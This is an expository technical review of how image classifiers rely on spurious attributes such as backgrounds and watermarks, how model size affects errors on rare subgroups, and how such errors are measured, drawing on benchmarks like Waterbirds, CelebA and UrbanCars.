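| Background misleads (5%) | 92.1% | 71% |
| **Average** | **92.1%** | **96.0%** |

Using the background lowers accuracy on the rare images by 21 points but raises average accuracy by almost four, so a developer who chose between these two classifiers on average accuracy would pick the one that uses the background. Ordinary training minimises loss rather than the number of errors, but it rewards using the background in a similar way.

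### Why the easier feature comes first

In that example, the background helps because the shape is noisy. But a network can rely on the background even when the shape alone is enough to classify every image correctly, because the network learns the easier feature first.

Suppose the shape always identifies the bird, but its signal is only a fifth as strong as the background's. The background indicates the correct class for 950 of 1,000 training images. Both weights start at zero, so the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. The first training step raises the background weight 4.5 times as much as the shape weight.

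Suppose that training adjusts only the background weight until the loss stops falling. The classifier then gives 95% to whichever class the background suggests, and the average loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. Under the usual loss function, each image pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. For the 950 images where the background suggests the right class, this probability has fallen from 50% to 5%. The overall push towards learning the shape is only 19% of its initial size, and half of it comes from the 50 images where the background misleads.

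A model with just two weights would still come to rely more on the shape after very long training, since only the shape fits all 1,000 images. A large network can instead memorise the 50 exceptions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how the network fits the majority with the spurious attribute, the loss on those images flattens out, and the network then overfits to the remaining minority.

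*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal account. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that a stronger first feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two linked features of unequal strength, in a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights. It also includes a small experiment on points in a plane. A slight shift of the points made it just possible to separate the two classes by horizontal position alone, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

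Starvation can be useful. If new images have the same dominant feature as the training images, ignoring the weaker ones may prevent overfitting.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

To measure reliance on a spurious attribute, researchers need to know its value for every image. Three datasets are standard.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background. The test set splits each class evenly between land and water, because otherwise the rare groups would have too few images to measure accuracy on them.

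CelebA consists of unaltered photographs, so its correlation between gender and hair colour is not artificial. Gender predicts hair colour better for men than for women. About 98% of the men in the training set have dark hair (here, any colour but blond), compared with 76% of the women. A classifier that labelled every man dark-haired would therefore be wrong about only 2% of them.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two spurious attributes at once. Each image shows a car in the centre and a smaller object to its right, both pasted onto a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as vans and pickups. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country cars usually appear on forest, field or desert roads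 beside a cow, a horse or a sheep. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25% of images. The paper's 2023 supplement gives 4,000 training images per class, so neither matches in only ten images per class.

| Dataset | Group | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 |
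| | Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 71,629 |
| | Dark-haired men | 66,874 |
| | Blond women | 22,880 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 |
| UrbanCars | Background and object both fit | 7,220 |
| | Only the background misleads | 380 |
| | Only the object misleads | 380 |
| | Both mislead | 20 |

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, recently repeated ordinary training on the first two datasets. Their results and the earlier ones all come from the same type of network, a ResNet-50:

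| Dataset | Study | Average accuracy | Weakest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Luo and colleagues | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Luo and colleagues | 95.5% | 44.6% |
| UrbanCars | Li, Evtimov and colleagues | 97.6% | 28.4% |

The UrbanCars figure is for images where both the background and the object are misleading. The network does worse on them than the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must be following the background and the object even when the car itself points to the other class. The Waterbirds results are less stable than the others. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across Luo and colleagues' three runs, so a single run is weak evidence for a small improvement. Sagawa and colleagues' average accuracy on Waterbirds weights each group by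 its share of the training set, which makes it higher than a plain average over their evenly split test set.

Training on these datasets also shows the order in which networks learn features. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, average accuracy was already 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%; with full training it was 60.0%. On UrbanCars, after one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the nearby object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%.

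The low scores come largely from how the network's last layer weighs bird against background, rather than from the images. Luo and colleagues cite a method called deep feature reweighting, which keeps an ordinarily trained network and retrains only its last layer on images balanced by group. It reaches 92.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so the earlier layers must already represent the birds well.

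### Suppressing one spurious attribute can strengthen another

Several training methods reduce reliance on a spurious attribute if the developer has labelled it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tried both on UrbanCars, with labels for one attribute or for both. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with each classifier's own average:

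| Training method | Labelled attribute | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

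With labels for only one attribute, both methods reduced reliance on that attribute and increased reliance on the other. For example, subsampling by object leaves at most 800 training images, in which the object no longer predicts the type of car. The background still matches the type of car in about 95% of these images, so it becomes the easiest feature available.

Subsampling with labels for both attributes solves this problem, but it leaves at most 80 images in total because the smallest group has ten, and average accuracy drops to 71.1%. The small losses in the last row are measured against that low average.

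Worst-group accuracy can improve while accuracy on another group falls. With group DRO on the object labels, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 40.8% on images where both attributes mislead, but fell from 82.3% to 64.3% on images where only the background misleads. A developer who reported only worst-group accuracy would miss this loss, even though the group it affects is 19 times as common in the training set.

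Spurious attributes also compete when nobody tries to suppress one. In the *MiMu* (2025) experiments, networks relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. When both correlated with the label in training, networks relied less on the background, and accuracy was between the levels measured with each attribute alone.

Classifiers also rely on watermarks outside artificial datasets. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. No carton pictures in the validation set have this text, and a standard ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of images across all classes. When the researchers overlaid similar text on every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.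 Adding the text also improved zero-shot CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, and the public web data used to train some of these models also contains watermarked cartons.

Here too, a fix for one attribute affected others. Training on images with altered textures made the network rely less on texture but more on watermarks. The researchers then trained a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and combined them according to which alteration an image most resembled. On UrbanCars this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. The method needs no attribute labels for individual images, but the developer has to know which attributes to alter.

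### Does balancing the subgroups cure the problem?

Balancing subgroup sizes covers only the attributes that someone has labelled, as the UrbanCars experiments show. Even for labelled subgroups, two recent studies give reason to doubt many developers' assumption that equal sizes give the best results.

Pan and colleagues trained networks on 343 different allocations of images to the four groups of a synthetic Waterbirds set and compared their adjusted accuracy on balanced test data. The best tenth of the allocations scored 95.9% to 96.6%, while the balanced one scored 95.3%. Many of the good allocations were far from balanced. The advantage over balance is small, and some of it may be luck, since they picked the best of many single runs. But the top allocations still scored 95.4% to 96.5% when repeated with three random seeds. I think this is good evidence that balance is unnecessary, but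 only weak evidence that it is harmful.

Very uneven data did cause trouble. In one experiment the groups had 6,404, 1,444, 1,124 and 28 images, and worst-group accuracy was 37.6%. Copying images until every group had 6,404 did not help: the worst group scored 36.6%. Each of the 28 images then appeared about 229 times, which adds no new birds or backgrounds. Pan and colleagues also used their two-feature model to calculate which change in the group sizes should raise adjusted accuracy fastest. Following that calculation, they increased the smallest group only to 857 and reduced the group of 1,444 to 811. Worst-group accuracy rose to 54.1%, which is better but still poor. (Their results for cutting every group to 28 images contain an error, because they put the worst group above the mean of all groups.)

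In the other study, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested when a subgroup's share of the data matters at all. They fine-tuned a trained model separately on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%, and repeated this for many subgroups in image and text data. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. But on photographs of skin lesions, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

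None of three common explanations (rarity in the original training data, low initial accuracy and very uneven classes) consistently predicted which subgroups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some subgroups with each trait gained nothing. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, yet training on more of their images brought no improvement.

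Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer depends on the model's embeddings. If the embeddings of two subgroups overlap, what the model learns from one carries over to the other. They measure the overlap by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_S |\mu(S)-\nu(S)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to any set $S$ of embeddings. Suppose that the distance between older and younger patients with the same diagnosis is 0.02. A classifier that sees only the embeddings is right on some region of them, and the share of patients in that region can differ by at most two percentage points between the age groups. No choice of training data for the last layer can create a larger gap.

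The proof covers only retraining the last layer. For fine-tuning whole networks, Alloula and colleagues found that separation correlates with sensitivity, and they report what they call preliminary evidence that the link is causal. Their hypothesis fits the Waterbirds results. Pan and colleagues estimated a separability of 8.0 for the background in their synthetic set and 2.1 for the type of bird. Images on land and on water should therefore have very different embeddings, and the group sizes should matter.

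Equal group sizes also do not protect a classifier when the content of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of species in the rare group of Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost notable worst-group accuracy, even though the group definitions stayed the same.

### Generative classifiers

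An ordinary classifier only has to learn which class an image belongs to, so it can stop once the background gives the answer. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\ p(x \mid y)\,p(y),$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of image $x$ given class $y$, and $p(y)$ is the frequency of the class. Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To classify an image, they added random noise to it and had the model predict that noise once for each class. The class with the smallest prediction error won. Such a model has to account for the bird as well as the background, so it still has something to learn from the majority images after it has mastered the backgrounds.

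They trained all models from scratch, without the usual pretraining on ImageNet, so these figures are not comparable with those for pretrained networks:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary classifier, balanced classes | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
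| Generative classifier | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large and required no group labels. The CelebA result is less impressive, because balancing the two hair colours did almost as well and had a higher average. Even the generative classifier was 22 points worse on its weakest CelebA group than on average. It also requires several passes through the model for every class, so it is slow when there are many classes.

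On tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data, accuracy rose from 78.3% with ordinary training to 90.8%. The spurious attributes there probably include differences in how hospitals stain and collect samples, which would be hard to label in advance.

### When a spurious attribute can be removed at all

If every waterbird in a dataset were on water and every landbird on land, the images and labels could not show whether the task was to recognise birds or backgrounds. A training method needs further information, such as group labels, a list of attributes to alter, or data from several sources.

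Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study the last case. They call each source an environment, for example one hospital or one camera. The true features predict the label in the same way everywhere, while the spurious ones vary between environments. A number $\gamma$ measures how much they vary. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are spurious. Otherwise, in a simplified linear model, the number of examples needed from each environment grows in proportion to

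$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ the number that carry the true features and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments.

Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the difference between environments cuts the total to a quarter. Two hospitals with very different equipment may therefore be more useful than ten similar ones. The differences must also affect every spurious feature. If all the hospitals use the same staining method, comparing them can't show that the stain is spurious.

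Even with enough data to identify the true feature, finding it may take too long in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the true feature from a moderate number of examples but take exponential time. They show that any fast method for finding it would also solve a related search problem that they assume is hard. The result depends on that assumption and concerns constructed worst cases, so it doesn't show that backgrounds or watermarks in real photographs are this difficult to remove.

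## What model size does to errors on rare subgroups

Larger classifiers, meaning those with more weights (also called parameters), usually have higher average accuracy, so a developer who finds a weak subgroup may want to switch to a larger model. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers disagreed about whether a larger model helps with such subgroups, mostly because they had trained their models in different ways.

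### Upweighting and subsampling

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied upweighting, which multiplies the loss on each training image so that every group counts equally. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of the training set that belongs to the group of image $i$. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so each of their images gets a weight of about 117. An image of a dark-haired woman gets 2.3.

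The researchers trained networks of increasing width on CelebA in this way. The narrowest could not fit all the training images, and its worst-group error on test images was 25.6%. As width increased, the networks came to fit every training image and average test error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and varied the number of random features that a simple classifier computed from the network's output. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 features and at least 42.4% for every classifier large enough to fit all the training images.

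Subsampling to equal group sizes reversed the trend, so that larger models did better on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, it left only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small upweighted network trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

### Why large models cancel the effect of upweighting

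A small network that relies on the background cannot memorise the minority images, so it gets them wrong. Upweighting those images increases the loss from these errors, which forces the network to learn to recognise the bird. A large network can fit every training image whichever feature it relies on. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training then favours the solution that requires the least memorisation.

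Suppose the background matches the label in 950 of 1,000 training images of birds, and the bird's shape is too unclear to identify it in 10% of the images. A network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 100, so training favours the background. Upweighting the 50 exceptions doesn't change how many there are. Subsampling to 50 images with a matching background and 50 with a misleading one still leaves 50 exceptions for a network that relies on the background, but only 10 for one that relies on shape.

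The paper makes this precise for a linear model with additional noise features, which the model can use to memorise single examples. Among all the classifiers that fit the training data, training picks the one with the smallest weights, and memorising an example makes the weights larger. Let $w_{\text{spu}}$ be the weights of a suitable classifier that ignores the true feature and $w_{\text{core}}$ those of any classifier that ignores the spurious one. Then

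$$\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ the number of all examples, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise features and each $\gamma$ a constant. The first quantity grows with the minority and the second with the whole training set, so a small enough minority tips the balance towards the spurious feature. The resulting theorem puts worst-group error at two thirds or more for a large model, and below a quarter for a model without noise features. It assumes an extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in 2,001.

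Once this linear model can fit every training example, upweighting some of them has no effect, because long training converges to the same classifier whatever the weights.

Simulations with milder imbalance showed the same pattern. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for the largest models. The harm from larger models disappeared when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

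In these experiments, the large models memorised the minority images using details that did not generalise to the rest of the group. In Feldman's theory of the long tail, by contrast, memorising a rare image helps a model classify new images that closely resemble it.

### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Upweighting and subsampling both require group labels. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the case where these labels are unavailable. They used ordinary training and varied the depth and width of several types of network, some randomly initialized and others pretrained on ImageNet.

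Larger pretrained networks made fewer errors on the worst group of Waterbirds, with worst-group error about 18% lower for a 152-layer ResNet than for an 18-layer one. Size made no significant difference on two CelebA tasks, and networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse as they grew. On a text task, as on Waterbirds, only pretrained models improved with size.

Even so, increasing model size was a poor substitute for training with group labels. Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA with ordinary training. Group DRO, which uses those labels, had reached 84.6% and 88.3% in earlier work.

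The two studies mostly agree about large models. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group results at every size. When Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 Waterbirds set-up with ordinary training, worst-group error for large classifiers settled at around 50%, not far from the 42.4% that such classifiers had achieved at best with upweighting. Large models lose most of the benefit of upweighting, a benefit that ordinary training never provided. The studies also differ in pretraining. The 2020 Waterbirds experiment enlarged only the classifier on top of fixed features, whereas a larger pretrained network can also supply better features.

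Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analyzed the problem mathematically in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, mainly using a model that predicts a number instead of a class. The outcome follows $y = \beta_0^\top x + \varepsilon$ in the minority and $y = \beta_1^\top x + \varepsilon$ in the majority, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The inputs $x$ have the same distribution in both groups, so they give no information about which rule applies. Once the model had more random features than training examples, adding more features reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. Subsampling reduced the minority's error further, mainly when the two rules differed strongly and the minority was small. When the rules were similar, discarding data made large models slightly worse.

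This supports Pham and colleagues, but only for regression. In a classification version of the same model, Maity and colleagues found that increasing model size helped the minority group if the angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ was less than 90 degrees and harmed it if the angle was greater. Increasing size could also harm the minority group in a plain linear regression with little noise.

| Study | Training method | What grew | Effect on the weakest group |
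|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Upweighting | Network width (CelebA), final classifier (Waterbirds) | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Subsampling | The same | Better |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, pretrained | Whole network | Better on Waterbirds, unchanged on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, from scratch | Whole network | Unchanged |
| Maity and colleagues | Ordinary, regression | Number of random features | Better or unchanged |
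| Maity and colleagues | Ordinary, classification | Number of random features | Better or worse, depending on how far the groups' rules conflict |

A developer with group labels can combine a large model with subsampling if the smallest group is big enough. The smallest group in UrbanCars was too small.

### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

All of these studies trained or fine-tuned their models on the task. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) instead tested 194 public models, CLIP and similar ones, as zero-shot classifiers. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and, between them, had been trained on 24 datasets ranging from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Each model classified ImageNet pictures, hair colour in CelebA (which has one spurious attribute) and cars in UrbanCars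 (which has two).

The main results are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

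Only the 0.05 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ImageNet accuracy also predicts performance on UrbanCars poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars group.

Sarridis and colleagues also split UrbanCars by whether the background, the nearby object, both or neither were misleading. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where both fit the car, 0.49 where only the background was misleading, 0.25 where only the object was and 0.16 where both were. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. The researchers suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context fits. That doesn't easily explain why the correlation with size was almost as high with a misleading background as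 with a fitting one. Larger size seems to help less mainly when the nearby object is misleading.

#### Models that differ only in size

Larger models often have more training data or newer designs too. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out 11 sets of models that differed only in size, which gave 26 pairs:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
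| Average change with the larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Pairs in which the larger model did better | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Pairs in which it did worse | 1 | 16 | 13 |

The last column is weak evidence that increasing model size hurts performance on rare subgroups. The 26 differences range from −48 to +35 points, with a standard deviation of about 24, and the pairs overlap because a model released in three sizes gives three pairs. Much of the average comes from five pairs that compare the base and large versions of SigLIP or its successor SigLIP2, all trained on the same 10 billion image-text pairs. The large version did 10 to 48 points worse in all five. In the other 21 pairs, the larger model did about 2 points better on average.

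Accuracy can also vary widely within a single set of models. Four CLIP models trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on UrbanCars, from smallest to largest. A developer who compared only the first two would conclude that accuracy falls sharply with size, but comparing the second and fourth would lead to the opposite conclusion.

These models cut an image into square patches before processing it, and the size of the patches had a somewhat steadier effect. In six of seven matched pairs, the model with 32-pixel patches scored lower on UrbanCars than the one with 16-pixel patches. The average drop across all seven pairs was 6.8 points. On CelebA, the models with larger patches did slightly better.

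#### Data size and curation

Averages for some of the training datasets show how much the data matters:

| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million, unfiltered | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million, unfiltered | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool, 1 billion, unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion, unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
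| DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl, 2.5 billion | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2, 2.5 billion, curated | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DFNDR, 2 billion, curated | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

The 25-point gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR and CommonCrawl, which Sarridis and colleagues class as unfiltered, can't be attributed to curation alone, as they do. The models trained on the two datasets also differ in design, and DFNDR comes from the developers of MobileCLIP2, the model family with the highest UrbanCars average. Other results contradict a general benefit from curation. Filtered DataComp and unfiltered CommonPool, with a billion pairs each, tie at 62.0%, although filtered DataComp is 23 points ahead on ImageNet, and the curated MetaCLIP2 data does worse than CommonCrawl. Curated and larger datasets did tend to give better results in seven sets of models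 that differed only in their training data. The benefit evidently depends a good deal on how the data is curated.

The benefit of more data may also level off. Within CommonPool, the UrbanCars score almost triples between 13 million and 1 billion pairs and then stops rising, while ImageNet accuracy gains another 21 points. The comparison is rough because each row averages different models, but the correlation of 0.41 is probably due in large part to datasets smaller than any a developer would now choose.

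#### How far the results reach

The study uses only two benchmarks for spurious attributes, one of which, UrbanCars, consists of composite images. It computes correlations as if its 194 models were independent, though 85 belong to one family. It includes no model above 3.6 billion parameters.

The wording of the class descriptions matters too. Sarridis and colleagues described urban cars as compact, sports or sedan cars and country cars as trucks, jeeps or pickups. The country class in UrbanCars also contains vans, which don't fit any of these words well, so some of the errors may have little to do with backgrounds or cows. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 sentence templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but, with 194 models, distinguishable from zero. The correlation between data size and accuracy rose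 to 0.49.

A low zero-shot score also doesn't prove that a model's embeddings lack the necessary information. The gains on Waterbirds came from retraining only the last layer, which left the embeddings unchanged. The 194-model comparison included no such retraining, so it provides little evidence about how size affects errors on rare subgroups after fine-tuning.

### Larger models that answer in words

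Vision-language models that answer questions about images are often much larger than image classifiers. Three studies from 2026 tested open models of this kind at several sizes. Two of the studies used general question-answering benchmarks, where a weak spot is usually a type of question, such as counting or comparing two photographs, rather than a rare kind of image within a class.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images, which the researchers resized to vary the amount of visual detail. They described the error rate by

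$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the language component and $R$ the number of visual tokens, the pieces into which the model divides the image. The floor $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large both became. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast size pays off. Its median was 0.19 for the InternVL models, so halving the part of the error that depends on size would take a language component about 38 times as large. For the QwenVL models the median was 0.59, and about three times the size would be enough.

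Zhao and colleagues compiled 19,890 records, each covering one question and one series of models. In 30.7% of them, accuracy averaged over all model sizes and resolutions was below 20%. The largest models may still have answered some of these questions correctly, but overall, the probability of the correct answer rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of settings with the least computation and the quarter with the most. For questions of medium difficulty, it rose by 0.239. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of these low scores may not be the models' failures.

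The floors were highest for particular combinations of scene and skill, such as reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes, where the estimate was 0.78. Most of the estimated floors for identifying objects, the skill closest to classification, were practically zero. This is reassuring about average performance, but a category with a floor near zero can still include a few questions that models keep getting wrong.

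In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They tested 19 models with 1 to 241 billion parameters on 29,386 questions. For each type of question, they counted how often only the smaller model was right and how often only the larger one was. On 150 jigsaw questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 44 right that the 32-billion-parameter version got wrong, while the larger version got 11 right that the smaller one got wrong. The smaller model's accuracy was therefore 22 percentage points higher.

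Saxena and colleagues recorded a case whenever the smaller model led by at least five questions, and found 375 in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Some must be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. But 13 types of question produced such cases in at least three of the four model families, which is harder to explain by chance. In 326 of the 375 cases, the larger model had at least twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Reversals were rarer between the smallest and largest models. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model led the largest by at least five questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

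The strongest reversals, in which a smaller model beats a larger one, occur on tasks that image classifiers don't perform, such as reassembling a picture or reasoning across several views. On landmark recognition, which is closer to classification, an InternVL model with 1 billion parameters beat the 2-billion-parameter version by 7.2 points on 400 yes-or-no questions. Parameter count may not be the cause, because models in the same family can also differ in training data and visual components.

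Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, gave large models actual classification tasks, phrased as questions. Four of the five datasets show people, with tasks such as recognising wavy hair in CelebA, and the fifth is Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on the weaker of two groups, averaged over the datasets, with the gap between the groups in brackets:

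| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) | 66.1% (3.9) | 66.6% (5.7) | 66.9% (7.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32 and 72 billion) | 75.7% (2.9) | 68.2% (7.7) | 76.3% (3.4) |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) | 61.6% (10.5) | 72.6% (2.1) | 74.4% (3.2) |
| Llama (11, 90 and 109 billion) | 69.3% (10.1) | 70.5% (11.1) | 76.1% (5.1) |

In every family, the largest model did best on the weaker group, but its gain over the smallest ranged from less than 1 point to almost 13. The middle Qwen model did far worse than the smallest one. The largest Llama model belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so its lead can't be attributed to size alone. The smallest Qwen model beat the largest LLaVA and Gemma models, which supports Tan and colleagues' advice to compare model families before paying for a larger version.

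These figures are not comparable with the worst-group accuracies elsewhere because the groups are much coarser. For Waterbirds, the benchmark compares all birds on land with all birds on water, so errors on waterbirds over land and on landbirds over water partly offset each other. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18's accuracy differed between the two backgrounds by only 2.9 points overall, but by an average of 33 points within each bird type. That average was 19 points for the largest LLaVA model and 6 for the largest Qwen model.

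## Measuring errors on subgroups that can be named in advance

A subgroup test can only reveal a gap between the groups it compares, so groups as coarse as all birds on land and all birds on water can hide large errors. Slice-based testing divides a held-out set more finely, by attributes that the developer names in advance and by their combinations:

1. Choose attributes that might affect the classifier, such as weather, camera angle or a patient's age.
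2. Label every held-out image with its value for each attribute.
3. Calculate the error rate for each value and each combination of values.
4. Attach a confidence interval to each rate.
5. Report the worst subgroups next to the average.

The third step needs a measure that is comparable between subgroups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a toolbox for testing medical image classifiers on subgroups. They warn against comparing precision, the share of positive answers that are right, because it depends on how common the disease is in each subgroup. Accuracy can also mislead. In their test on skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because some had a higher share of malignant lesions, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) did not. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random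 image without it, so it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three techniques for measuring errors on the unlabelled subsets of a class and found that performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labels the test set with them, but the training set needs no new labels. The hip fracture results came from this technique. On limb X-rays, it showed that a classifier had an AUC of 0.91 for abnormal images overall, 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.98 for metal hardware such as screws. Hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, so a classifier can perform well on a rare subgroup.

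In error auditing, an expert looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist did this for a network trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, and who are in much less danger than untreated patients. Precision was also lower without a drain (0.60 compared with 0.90), though part of that gap may be because such cases were rarer.

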